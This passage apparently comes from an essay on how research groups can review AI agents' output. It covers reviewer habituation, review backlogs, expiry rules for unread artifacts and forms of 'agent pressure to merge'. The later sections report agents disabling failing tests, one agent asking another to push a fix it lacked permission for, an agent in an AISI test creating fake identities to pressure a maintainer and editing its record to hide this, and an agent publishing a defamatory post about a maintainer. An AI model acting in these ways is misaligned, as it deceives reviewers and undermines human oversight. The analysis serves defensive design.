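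That argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers comment when they find something wrong, so better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The longer wait doesn't settle the question either, because it includes the time before a reviewer opened the change. Yu and colleagues did not measure reading time or code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

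#### Looking for habituation in the comments

Reviewers who become careless might write vaguer comments before their approvals rise, which would give a group some warning. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked for this in 10,104 comments by the same reviewers. The two papers share a lead author and a dataset, so the second doesn't independently confirm the rise in approvals.

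They measured how varied the comments' vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code, and how often they requested action. None of the four measures declined steadily with experience, and the average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words. Together with the earlier results, this suggests that reviewers left fewer comments, but the ones they did leave were much like before.

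Another method, which used a language model to convert each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, found that most reviewers' later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would explain. A small neural network used these numbers to predict whether a group of comments came from the earlier or later half of a reviewer's record. It scored 0.74 on F1, which combines precision and recall, compared with 0.71 for answering "later" every time.

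Even a better score would not have shown that reviewers were careless, because a reviewer's comments also change when she moves to another part of a project. A research group shouldn't rely on the wording of comments to tell when reviewers are getting tired.

### Better agents or less scrutiny

The approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers have good reason to trust the work or are being careless. In the invented example below, reviewers initially catch 80% of defects, and they mistakenly stop 10% of sound artifacts throughout.

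| | Defective submissions | Share of defects caught | Approval rate | Escapes per 100 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 80% | 76% | 4 |
| Agents improve | 10% | 80% | 83% | 2 |
| Reviewers check less | 20% | 45% | 83% | 11 |

Approvals rise from 76% to 83% in both cases, but the number of defects that escape halves in one and nearly triples in the other.

Both changes may also happen at the same time. Reviewers who rarely find anything wrong have good reason to speed up, but doing so makes them less likely to notice a rare defect. Their trust is also based on how the agent has behaved so far, and its next update may change that behavior.

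The group could already plant defects to estimate its catch rate, and repeating the test every month would help detect declining scrutiny. A falling catch rate on planted defects of similar difficulty would point to less scrutiny, even if the agents had improved. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person look again when one reviewer approves many changes in a row. Both measures should take little effort, but they didn't test either.

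### A company that doubled its output

Evidence from after the merge would help separate the two explanations, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some. It studies a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering output, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

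The company reached the target after ten months. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times compared with early 2025, while the number of people who reviewed them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed in the following ways:

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
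| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment than before. About a third of all pull requests received no human review.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that merged stayed roughly flat, slipping from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers opened more bug fixes but also more new features, and the difference between the two increases was negligible.

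After the June announcement, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge.

#### A shorter queue for a different reason

A backlog can seem to disappear when waiting times fall, as they did at the company. He and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile time from first commit (saved change) to merge, among merged changes, peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell.

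But for changes that a person reviewed and commented on, the figure rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114 and was still about 73 in 2026. The average improved because fewer changes were going through close review, not because reviewers had become faster at it. A research group should therefore report the wait for close review separately, along with the share of artifacts that get it.

### How both findings can be true

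Yu and colleagues report rising approval and fewer comments, while He and colleagues report steady merge rates and more comments on AI-written changes. The two studies make different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

The 9% difference is compatible with the fall in comments because it compares two kinds of change in the same month, while the fall compares the same reviewers at different times. If comments per change fell from 2.18 to 1.09 for AI-written changes and from 2 to 1 for other changes, AI-written changes would still draw 9% more comments, though both figures had halved. The company's own trend is consistent with the open-source result, since fewer of its changes received any written comment from a person.

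Approval rates can also rise while merge rates stay flat. Yu and colleagues counted individual reviews, and one pull request may get several before it merges. If reviewers approve on the first review instead of the third, the share of approving reviews rises even if the same changes merge.

The steady revert rate is stronger evidence against serious harm, but a defect leads to a revert only if somebody notices it. When the number of pull requests triples, a steady rate also means about three times as many reverts. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss unnoticed defects, outages, and code that is hard to maintain.

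Automated review may also have made up for some of the lost human attention. The share of pull requests it covered grew from about a fifth to more than four-fifths over the same period. If it caught what people missed, reverts would stay flat even though human scrutiny had fallen. In that case, the result supports replacing some human review with machine review at a company like this one, but it doesn't show that a group could cut human review without replacing it.

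The two studies make it fairly clear that people are checking each change less closely, but they don't show how much of this is justified or how much harm it does. Research groups have more reason to worry than software companies, because a wrong finding rarely causes a visible failure like a crash. The patch that skips blank answers would have counted as a success on all of the company's measures for the month before anyone noticed the mistake.

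### Who bears the cost of review

An agent saves time for the person who runs it, but somebody else usually has to check the result. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Of the respondents, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. One respondent thought it unfair and unsustainable if a change saved its author ten minutes but took the reviewer an hour to check.

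Rahman and colleagues call the extra work "reviewability debt". It builds up when a change looks finished but its author hasn't explained it, tested it properly or taken responsibility for it. For example, if the overnight report omits how the script scored blank answers, the colleague has to work that out from the patch, although the researcher who ran the agent could have asked the agent to explain it in a sentence.

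Respondents said they were stricter with AI-written changes. Rahman and colleagues asked how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if it passed all the automated tests. For changes meant to reorganize code without altering its behaviour, 52% said they were likely to accept one written by a person, and 20% one written by an AI. The true gap may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and put more emphasis on human explanation.

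This fits poorly with the rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues measured, especially since Rahman and colleagues recruited some respondents through the same AIDev dataset. People may believe they check more carefully than they do. The survey also came later, and people with strong views about AI-written code may have been more willing to answer it. A group should give more weight to recorded behaviour than to stated caution when the two differ.

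Reviewers in the survey also said they put off AI-written changes with vague descriptions (65%), very large changes that nobody had split up (51%) and changes that altered behaviour without adding tests (51%). Because reviewers don't take changes in order, the work that most needs attention may wait longest. Some respondents wanted to limit how many AI-written pull requests one contributor could have open at once. This would reduce arrivals, which seems the right approach under the queue model when reviewers are already at capacity.

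#### How load and polish affect reviewers

Online discussions among programmers suggest how the load wears reviewers down. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) quotes a team with six reviewers that received 30 pull requests a day. If each request took an hour and a half to review, a reviewer's share of five would take most of a working day.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws a causal theory from such discussions. As people spend more time reviewing and less time writing code, they become less motivated to review. Polished output makes them less suspicious, while output that varies between runs makes them more suspicious. These are programmers' own explanations, not measured effects. The point about polish probably matters for research, though, since an agent can write a tidy six-page report about a false result.

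#### Predicting which changes will be expensive

A group that knew in advance which artifacts would take the most time to review could plan its reviewers' week. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tried to predict this for 33,707 agent-written pull requests, also from AIDev. They found two very different kinds of pull request, the 28.3% that merged within a minute of opening and others that led to long exchanges with reviewers.

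Dao and colleagues take the fast merges as a sign that agents do well on narrow tasks. But nearly all of them came from one agent, Codex, and other agents' changes hardly ever merged that fast. The fast merges had a median of 68 changed lines, and a reviewer reading 500 lines an hour gets through only about eight in a minute. People either read these changes before opening the pull request or merged them without reading them closely. The data doesn't show which, so a quick merge isn't evidence that the code was good.

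The long exchanges impose what Dao and colleagues call an "attention tax", since reviewers may explain a problem only for the agent to abandon the work. They counted a pull request as abandoned if the project rejected it and no new commit followed within 14 days of the feedback. By this strict definition, they found that only 3.8% of 2,364 pull requests with human feedback were abandoned. The person behind the agent may be as much to blame as the agent, which generally doesn't return to a pull request unless someone tells it to.

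Their model predicts which pull requests will take the most effort to review, using information available when a pull request opens, such as its size and the types of file it changes. They classify a pull request as high-effort if it is in the top fifth by number of reviews and comments. The model ranked a high-effort pull request above a lower-effort one about 96% of the time on later pull requests, and 83% of the time in projects outside its training data. A team that looked at the 20% of pull requests with the highest predicted effort would find 69% of the high-effort ones.

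Such a forecast could help a research group schedule reviews or send sprawling submissions back to be split. The group shouldn't use it to decide which changes get a close look, because it predicts how much discussion a change will cause, not whether the change is wrong. The model would probably predict little discussion for the short scoring patch from the overnight run.

### Backlogs in research

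The measurements closest to research come from the code of open-source AI research projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares pull requests up to June 2026 with those from the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of the early 2024 rate on changes that used AI, and to 46% on the rest.

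Formal reviews continued, though. Throughout the period, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that used AI, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap. As at the company that doubled its output, people kept approving changes but wrote less about them.

Some of the fall in comments may have causes other than carelessness. If AI tools write longer code for the same task, comments per thousand lines will fall even if reviewers work just as hard. The drop on changes with no sign of AI could come from undetected AI use, or from reviewers having less time for everyone. These are also reviews of code, so they don't show whether anyone checked the results the code produced.

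None of these studies measures backlogs at journals or preprint servers. The queue model also applies to journals, but most journal reviewers are volunteers who can decline, so more submissions may also mean more time spent finding reviewers. Preprint servers screen papers only lightly before posting them, so their backlog consists of posted papers that readers have not yet vetted, which nobody counts.

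#### Mathlib

Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean, has kept its standards and let its review queue grow. Lean checks the proofs, but people must still decide whether a definition is useful, whether it fits the rest of the library and whether others can build on it. According to *Growing Mathlib* (2025), anyone may review a contribution and approved reviewers can recommend it, but only a maintainer can accept it.

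Rothgang's talk *Growing mathlib* counts 650 contributors and 53 reviewers, 26 of whom are maintainers. Only maintainers can accept a change, so there is one for every 25 contributors. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes review as the bottleneck on the library's growth and introduces a benchmark, built from mathlib's past pull requests, to test whether language models can help.

The Lean community at least makes its queue public. *The mathlib review queue* lists every contribution ready for review and the total time each has spent in the queue. A research group could easily do the same, which would keep reviewers from losing track of old submissions.

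*Lean Pool* (2026) argues that Mathlib grows only at a steady rate because of its strict human review. The queue model predicts this when reviewers work at a fixed speed, however much arrives. To get around the bottleneck, the paper offers a separate library that AI agents expand and maintain. Lean still checks the proofs, while automated style checks and a language model take over the review of definitions and theorem statements.

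That removes the queue for human approval, but it also leaves machines to check that the theorems mean what they should, as the faulty translation of 26 textbooks largely did. Each reader then has to do the review that Mathlib's reviewers do once, before the merge.

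## Expiry of unreviewed artifacts

A group can stop its review backlog from growing, without lowering its standards or running fewer agents, by letting some artifacts leave the queue unread. An expiry rule specifies in advance what happens to an artifact if no reviewer responds by the deadline.

### What silence means

If nobody has opened the overnight patch after two weeks, the gate's software can leave it in the queue, merge it or refuse it.

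Unreviewed artifacts stay in the queue unless someone writes a rule for removing them. In Open Journal Systems, software that academic journals use to handle submissions, editors had no easy way to remove submissions that authors never finished. Users had asked for bulk deletion at least twice, according to *Helsinki 2022 Sprint Notes Released* (2022) from PKP, the project behind the software. A neglected queue can also end up being cleared all at once. In June 2016 DefinitelyTyped, a shared collection of type definitions for JavaScript libraries, declared "bankruptcy" and closed every unresolved pull request from before May, according to Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues (2023) in *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development*.

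If the software merges every artifact that nobody objects to before the deadline, silence counts as consent. This can work in a small committee whose members read everything. In the earlier example, where agents submit 200 artifacts a week and reviewers check 120, the software would merge the other 80 unread. At the earlier defect rate of 5%, that would add 4 defective artifacts a week to the 1.2 that escape careful review. The gate would also let more artifacts through as agents submitted more. The staging area would fail its exit condition, because time alone would move artifacts into the trusted line.

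An expiry rule rejects an artifact if nobody approves it by a deadline. GitHub applies this rule to jobs that need a person's approval before they start. If nobody approves a job within 30 days, it fails automatically, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*. Failure at the deadline doesn't mean the work is poor, because nobody has judged its quality.

### Artifacts, approvals and files

An expired artifact is no longer a candidate for the trusted line, but the group may still keep its files. For example, GitHub's *Close Stale Issues and PRs* tool, which closes inactive pull requests, deletes a closed request's branch only if the team turns that option on.

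An approval can expire too. Under the SLSA rule, it expires when someone edits the work. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an optional setting that also dismisses an approval if merging a related pull request alters the changes the reviewer approved.

Research needs a broader version of this rule. If a colleague approves a results table on Monday and someone merges a corrected scoring script on Tuesday, the table's numbers are out of date even though its text hasn't changed. The gate should therefore void an approval when any of the artifact's recorded inputs changes. Voiding it after every change to the trusted line would be too strict, because at Anthropic's rate of one merge every three seconds, no approval would last long enough to use.

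Artifacts that depend on one another also need a common deadline. If the overnight patch expired while a reviewer was still reading the results table that depends on it, the table could not merge either. The cleaned dataset doesn't depend on the patch, so its review could continue.

### When the clock starts

Many expiry rules are based on inactivity. By default, GitHub's tool labels a pull request stale after 60 days without activity and closes it seven days later. Any edit or comment restarts the count, though a team can choose to count from the day the request opened. The preprint server arXiv removes a submission left unfinished for 14 days, and any update restarts that period, according to its help page *Submission Status*.

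An April 2024 copy of Wikipedia's criteria for speedy deletion allows the deletion of a draft that no human has edited for six months. But nominating a weak draft for deletion counts as an edit, so it can extend the draft's life to nearly a year, according to the essay *Drafts are not checked for notability or sanity* on Wikipedia's project pages.

An inactivity clock makes sense for human authors because an edit suggests somebody still cares about the work. An agent can rename a variable every few weeks with almost no effort. It may even prevent its work from expiring by accident, for example by updating its patch every night to match the main branch. Counting only human edits would not help much if the agent works through a person's account. For agents' work, the clock should start at submission, and only reviewers should be able to pause it.

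Research groups need a way to pause the expiry clock, or a deadline could pass while someone is halfway through checking a proof. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, lets its drafts lapse after six months but keeps a draft valid while its steering group is reviewing it for publication. A research group could pause the clock when a reviewer takes up an artifact and set a second limit in case the reviewer forgets it. GitHub's tool can also exempt pull requests that carry a certain label. Agents shouldn't have permission to add labels, because they could use it to exempt their own work.

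A single timer also runs out regardless of who needs to act next. Rahman, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?*, studied 14,234 stalled pull requests from 19 projects that use stale bots, programs that warn about inactive requests and usually close them later. Based on the general discussion, reviewers had to act next in 33% of cases, authors in 20% and both in 35%. The rest involved outside obstacles such as failing tests. Authors therefore often lost work because a reviewer hadn't answered.

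arXiv avoids this by never expiring submissions that are on hold for its own checks. A research group can't copy that exemption without letting its backlog grow again, but it can record whose turn it was when each artifact expired.

### The queue with a two-week limit

With 200 submissions and 120 reviews a week, the backlog grows by 80 a week at first. If reviewers take the oldest first, after five weeks the backlog reaches 400 and its oldest artifacts are two weeks old. From then on, a two-week limit removes 80 artifacts a week, and the backlog stays at about 400.

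For a arrivals and s reviews a week, where a is larger than s, and a limit of T weeks:

backlog, oldest first = aT

backlog, newest first = (a − s)T

share that expires = 1 − s/a

The backlog is smaller when reviewers take the newest artifacts first, because the artifacts they review have hardly waited. Suppose 40 artifacts arrive each night and reviewers check 24 the next day. Newer artifacts always go ahead of the other 16, which stay in the queue until they expire.

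| Time limit | Backlog, oldest first | Age at review, oldest first | Backlog, newest first | Age at review, newest first | Expire unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 200 | Nearly 1 week | 80 | Same day | 40% |
| 2 weeks | 400 | Nearly 2 weeks | 160 | Same day | 40% |
| 4 weeks | 800 | Nearly 4 weeks | 320 | Same day | 40% |

A longer limit doesn't save more work, because the share that expires depends only on arrivals and review capacity. That share will be higher than 40% if reviewers lose time to holidays or to artifacts that expire halfway through a review. When capacity exceeds arrivals, the limit has little effect. In the textbook model, with 114 arrivals and capacity for 120, fewer than one artifact in 100,000 would take more than two weeks.

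Queueing theorists have studied customers who give up waiting since at least the 1960s. *Fluid Limits for Overloaded Multiclass FIFO Single-Server Queues with General Abandonment* (2012) covers overloaded queues that serve customers in order of arrival. A fluid limit replaces individual customers with a steady flow, much as the calculation above does. In most of these models, customers differ in how long they will wait, whereas every artifact here has the same deadline.

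Reviewing the newest artifacts first looks better on these numbers, since reviewers see work while the person who requested it still remembers why. But whether an artifact is reviewed before it expires then depends on the day it was submitted, and an agent can move its work up the queue by resubmitting it. Neither order considers an artifact's value.

Reviewers could instead glance at every artifact and choose which ones to review in full. At 120 reviews in a 40-hour week, a full review takes 20 minutes. Spending one minute on each of 200 artifacts would take as long as ten full reviews, so 45% would expire without a full review instead of 40%, but someone would have looked at each one. That seems worthwhile if a minute is enough to recognize important work.

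### What stale bots changed

Khatoonabadi and colleagues studied 20 large open-source projects for a year before and a year after each adopted a stale bot. They extended each measure's earlier trend and compared it with what happened:

| Measure | Difference from the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Pull requests closed without merging, first month | 15% more |
| Pull requests closed without merging, by the end of the year | 10% fewer |
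| Pull requests merged, by the end of the year | 24% fewer |
| Wait for a first review, among merged requests | 21% shorter |
| Comments per pull request | No significant change |
| Active contributors per month | 14% fewer |

Merges still rose over the year, but more slowly than before. The comparison assumes that the earlier trends would have continued, which is doubtful if projects adopt a bot just as they start having problems.

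The bots did not reliably shrink backlogs either. By the paper's counts, nine of the 20 projects averaged fewer open pull requests in the year after adopting the bot than they had on the day they adopted it, and ten averaged more. Some of those ten projects were probably growing, and bot settings varied widely. The package collection Nixpkgs had the largest backlog, at 2,054, and never let the bot close anything.

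The fall in contributors may reflect frustration with the bots. Rahman, Akter and colleagues found that only 40% of the 7,042 people whose pull requests had stalled contributed again, though they present this as an association, since people also leave projects for other reasons. In research, the people who run agents could be discouraged in the same way, though the agents themselves would not be. A junior researcher whose agents' work keeps expiring unread may stop submitting it and start using it privately.

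### Agents' pull requests that timed out

Expiry already removes many code changes written by AI agents. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) examined 306 rejected bug fixes by four coding agents. The most common reason they could identify was automatic closure for inactivity, which accounted for 53 rejections (17.3%). They found no clear reason for 151 others. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 12.3% of rejected security changes were closed for inactivity.

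Some of these closures came from the agent's side. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) gives an example in which the coding agent Devin announced that it was closing a pull request after seven days of inactivity. In *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), 27 of the 30 automatic closures involved a single agent, which would fit a timer built into that agent. If so, those 27 closures show how long one agent waits before withdrawing its work, and are little evidence of how projects use deadlines.

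Reviewers also reject work unread without waiting for a deadline. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers had closed most of the requests they marked as AI slop without comment or review. They closed some of the rest because of the author's profile or because the code looked machine-written. Rejecting work this way clears the queue faster than a timer, which discards careful and careless agents' work alike. It also lets maintainers use what they know about the author, but it lets their prejudices influence the decision too.

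### The case for discarding unread work

The argument for expiry is that a group loses little by discarding what nobody read in time, because agents can easily make an artifact again, artifacts lose value with age, and a limited queue protects careful review. Each of these premises fails for some kinds of work.

#### Regenerating is cheap

The group could easily repeat the overnight run because it took one night of computing, but a rare good result is harder to recover. If one run in 50 finds a certain proof, finding it again takes 50 runs on average, and somebody has to check the failed runs along the way. If nobody read the first proof, the group won't know to look for it again.

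Some runs also take a lot of computation each time they are repeated. Training a model on 64 processors for a week uses more than 10,000 processor-hours, and a group that deletes the model has to use that many again to recreate it.

A new run cannot replace the original files in an investigation. Someone who asks in March what an agent did in January needs the files from January, because the agent may have changed since. A fixed deletion date would also help an agent or a person with something to hide, who could wait for the files to be deleted.

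#### Age lowers value

Some artifacts do lose value with age, such as a baseline for a model that everyone has stopped using or a patch to a script that someone has since rewritten. There is little evidence on how common this is. Among the rejected security changes, 1.4% were obsolete, and Abujadallah and colleagues found that another change had superseded 5.9% of the fixes. Both figures are probably too low, because so many closures had no stated reason.

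In a 2016 debate on Wikipedia's talk page on user pages, an editor objected that a draft's age is irrelevant to whether it should be kept. That is right for a proof, because its validity does not change with age.

Delaying a safety warning makes matters worse. For example, an agent might find students' names in the exam dataset, and more colleagues might copy the data while its report sits unread. When the deadline for such a report passes, the software should send it to a named person, then up the hierarchy until somebody reads it. Reading the report does not count as reviewing it, so it still needs a review before it can merge.

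#### A limited queue protects scrutiny

Expiry lets reviewers keep their pace instead of rushing. In the earlier example, careful review of 120 artifacts a week let 3.8 fewer defective ones escape than fast review of all 200. But expiry also discards sound work. If reviewers wrongly stop 10% of sound artifacts at either speed, about 103 sound ones merge each week under careful review and 171 under fast review. The group loses 68 sound artifacts to prevent 3.8 escapes, or about 18 for each escape prevented. Whether that is worth it depends on how much other work would rely on a defective artifact.

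The evidence that time limits improve review is weak. After projects adopted stale bots, which flag and close inactive pull requests, merged pull requests got their first reviews sooner, but reviewers didn't comment more. A deadline could even encourage rushing. If reviewers take the oldest artifacts first, everything they pick up is about to expire, and they may approve a promising report because they don't want to lose it.

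### Deleting the artifact and keeping its record

Most of these objections are to deleting files, so a group can meet them by no longer considering the artifact for merging but keeping its files, or at least a record. Wikipedia's administrators can restore deleted drafts, and an editor on the talk page for the speedy deletion criteria describes deletions of abandoned drafts as "refundable". Expired Internet drafts remain available for reference, with a notice that they have expired.

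Text rarely takes up enough storage to justify deleting it. If 80 artifacts expire each week and each takes up five megabytes, a year's worth comes to about 21 gigabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for a single 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter. A group can reasonably keep all code, tables and reports for a year or more, and decide separately about each large model or dataset before deleting it. It also needs a way to suspend deletion during an investigation, controlled by someone who didn't run the agent.

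Where the group does delete an artifact, the record should hold:

- the prompt, the agent's version and the list of inputs, so that someone can repeat the run
- the artifact's hash, which can show whether a copy that turns up later is genuine
- the dates, whose turn it was to act, and whether anyone opened the artifact
- the status "expired, not reviewed", so that nobody mistakes it for a rejection

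The record should describe the question the agent worked on but leave out its answer. Otherwise the claim "rewording makes no difference" would remain in the group's files after the table supporting it was deleted, and nobody could check it.

The group can also test the expiry rule by reviewing five random expired artifacts a week, which would take about 4% of the reviewers' time. After six months it would have 130 examples and a fair idea of what it was losing. If many turned out to be valuable, the group could hire reviewers or run fewer agents.

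### Resubmission

An agent can submit an expired artifact again within seconds. If agents resubmit a share p of everything that expires, total submissions per week settle at

A = (a − ps) / (1 − p)

With 200 new artifacts, 120 reviews and a two-week limit, reviewed oldest first, this gives:

| Share of expired artifacts resubmitted | Submissions per week | Expire per week | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
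| 0% | 200 | 80 | 400 |
| 50% | 280 | 160 | 560 |
| 75% | 440 | 320 | 880 |
| 90% | 920 | 800 | 1,840 |

If agents resubmit everything, the backlog will keep growing by 80 artifacts a week, as it did before the group set a limit. It will also look less serious than it is, because no artifact will appear to be more than two weeks old.

Critics of stale bots complain of duplicate pull requests and scattered discussions. arXiv warns authors that deleting and resubmitting work on hold will only delay it further. It also limits each author to two new submissions a month and three active submissions. A research group would have to apply such a limit to the person who runs the agents rather than to each agent, since one person can start any number of agents.

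It is better to let only a person request a resubmission, which at least shows that somebody wants the result. The new submission should carry over the old record and any review comments. Otherwise an agent could get rid of a reviewer's objections by letting the artifact expire and submitting it as new. Comparing hashes won't reveal this after even a tiny edit, but the software can flag a submission with the same prompt and inputs as an expired one.

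## Agent pressure to merge

Agent pressure is anything an agent does that makes approval more likely or faster without improving the artifact. For example, an agent might resubmit an expired artifact unchanged, which gives it another chance of approval.

The definition depends on effects, so nobody has to know what an agent intended, or whether it can intend anything. An agent may remind a reviewer every morning because somebody set a timer, its training rewarded finished tasks, or its operator told it to wear the reviewer down. The reviewer gets the same messages in each case, and the gate has to withstand them. The cause matters when the group decides who is responsible and what to fix.

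### Five forms

| Form | What the overnight agent might do | Why it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Submit 40 variants of its report | Reviewers have less time for each one |
| Persuasive description | Call the result "robust" and leave out the blank answers | The reviewer judges the description instead of the work |
| Repeated requests | Ask again every morning, or take a rejected patch to another reviewer | Each request is another chance of approval |
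| Request to a third party | Ask an agent with more access to merge the patch | The third party may not know why the first agent lacks that access |
| Public or social pressure | Complain in the group's main channel that a reviewer is blocking progress | Refusing now costs the reviewer something |

A high volume of submissions weakens a gate mainly by creating a backlog, which leads reviewers to check each artifact less carefully. Repeated requests to merge the same artifact work even on careful reviewers. If each review independently has a chance q of passing a defective artifact, the chance that at least one of n reviews passes it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A gate that misses 20% of defects therefore has a 67% chance of passing a defective artifact within five attempts. A reviewer who can see four earlier rejections will probably be more careful, which is another reason to attach past review comments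 to each new submission.

The definition also covers tampering with the automated checks. According to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, some agents respond to failing tests by removing or disabling them. This makes approval more likely without putting pressure on any person.

### A clear and accurate summary

Suppose the agent attaches a half-page summary that accurately describes every change in its patch, and the reviewer finishes in ten minutes instead of thirty. The summary doesn't improve the patch, so a literal reading of the definition would count it as agent pressure. That would be odd, since vague descriptions are a common reason reviewers put off AI-written changes.

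The definition makes more sense if it covers only acts that would help a defective artifact pass review. A persuasive summary of the overnight patch would do that, whereas an accurate one would help the reviewer reject the patch by mentioning that the script now skips blank answers.

Approval rates alone can't distinguish the two. In this invented example, agents submit 1,000 artifacts, of which 50 are defective:

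| | Sound artifacts approved | Defective artifacts approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summaries | 855 | 10 | 865 |
| Accurate summaries | 893 | 5 | 898 |
| Persuasive summaries | 874 | 24 | 898 |

A summary can put pressure on a reviewer to merge even if every sentence in it is true. The overnight agent could truthfully write that all tests passed and that the model got 80% of its scored answers right on both wordings. The reviewer would have no reason to ask how many answers the script had left unscored. The omission may not be a deliberate attempt to mislead, but the effect on the reviewer is the same.

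### A request to another agent

The outage agent at Anthropic asked another Claude instance to push its fix. It only needed to find an agent with permissions it lacked, not persuade a reviewer, but human review still stopped the fix.

Clinton writes that his team now treats agents as a new type of insider threat. The team's message logs feed a monitoring system that raises an alert when an agent misbehaves. He describes a single incident and doesn't say how many similar requests have since appeared in the logs.

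### Fake identities in a security test

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused.

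AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but the test conditions made deception easier. The agents had open internet access, AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and the instructions didn't prohibit manipulating people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. It also isn't sure whether the agent thought the whole scenario was fictional.

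A research group would be harder to fool with invented people, since its members know one another and their employer issues their accounts. The agent's persistence is more relevant to such a group. AISI concludes that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. If so, how a group words its requests may matter. An agent told to find out whether rewording lowers accuracy is done once it reports an answer, but an agent told to get the report merged still has to get past a sceptical reviewer.

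### A public attack on a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires a human who can show they understand the change. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It had searched his past contributions and personal information for material, and it presented some invented details as fact. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied to the closure with a link to the post, so anyone following the request could see it.

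In a second post, *Two Hours of War*, crabby-rathbun (2026) listed next steps that included watching whether Shambaugh would back down, perhaps appealing to matplotlib's other maintainers, and continuing to contribute to open source. The agent later apologized but kept submitting code to other projects.

An appeal against a rejection isn't always pressure, because new evidence about a patch can help reviewers correct a mistake. The agent also argued that maintainers should judge code by its quality and not by who wrote it, which is a reasonable point to raise. But its attack on Shambaugh's supposed insecurity had no bearing on whether the patch was good.

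#### Who directed the agent

An anonymous person came forward in mid-February as the agent's operator and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. The operator describes sending the agent replies of five to ten words, such as telling it to answer comments without asking first. One clause literally means that the operator told the agent what to say, but the context suggests that a "not" is missing.

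Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. He argues for autonomy partly because the attack appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that continued day and night. That is good evidence that software was running, but the operator could have instructed it at any point.

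The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality, which included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. The agent could edit this file, and the operator claims not to know when the line about backing down appeared. The evidence suggests the agent had little supervision, but nobody has verified the operator's identity or account.

### The pressure on the xz maintainer

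People used similar methods before agents did. XZ Utils, a set of free data-compression tools, depended for years on one maintainer, Lasse Collin, who worked on it in his own time. Collin came under pressure in 2022, two years before it emerged that a contributor using the name Jia Tan had planted a backdoor, a hidden way into computers running the software.

According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, someone called Dennis Ens asked on 19 May 2022 whether the Java version still had a maintainer. Collin apologized for being slow, said his resources were too limited, and mentioned that Tan might take on a bigger role. On 27 May someone called Jigar Kumar complained that a patch had waited more than a month, and on 7 June he wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that many people now believe these accounts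 were fake identities created to make Collin accept another maintainer. Tan eventually became co-maintainer and could then add code without anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024).

The complaints in 2022 helped make Tan an approver, so they did not have to get the backdoor itself approved. A reviewer who looked for pressure only around the malicious change would have missed them. A research group should therefore require two people to agree before anyone, human or agent, gains the right to approve merges.

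Tan had contributed to the project since at least late 2021, so the campaign took a lot of patience. By contrast, all the unsanctioned behaviour AISI found, including the invented supporters, took place within four days.

### A result that spread without approval

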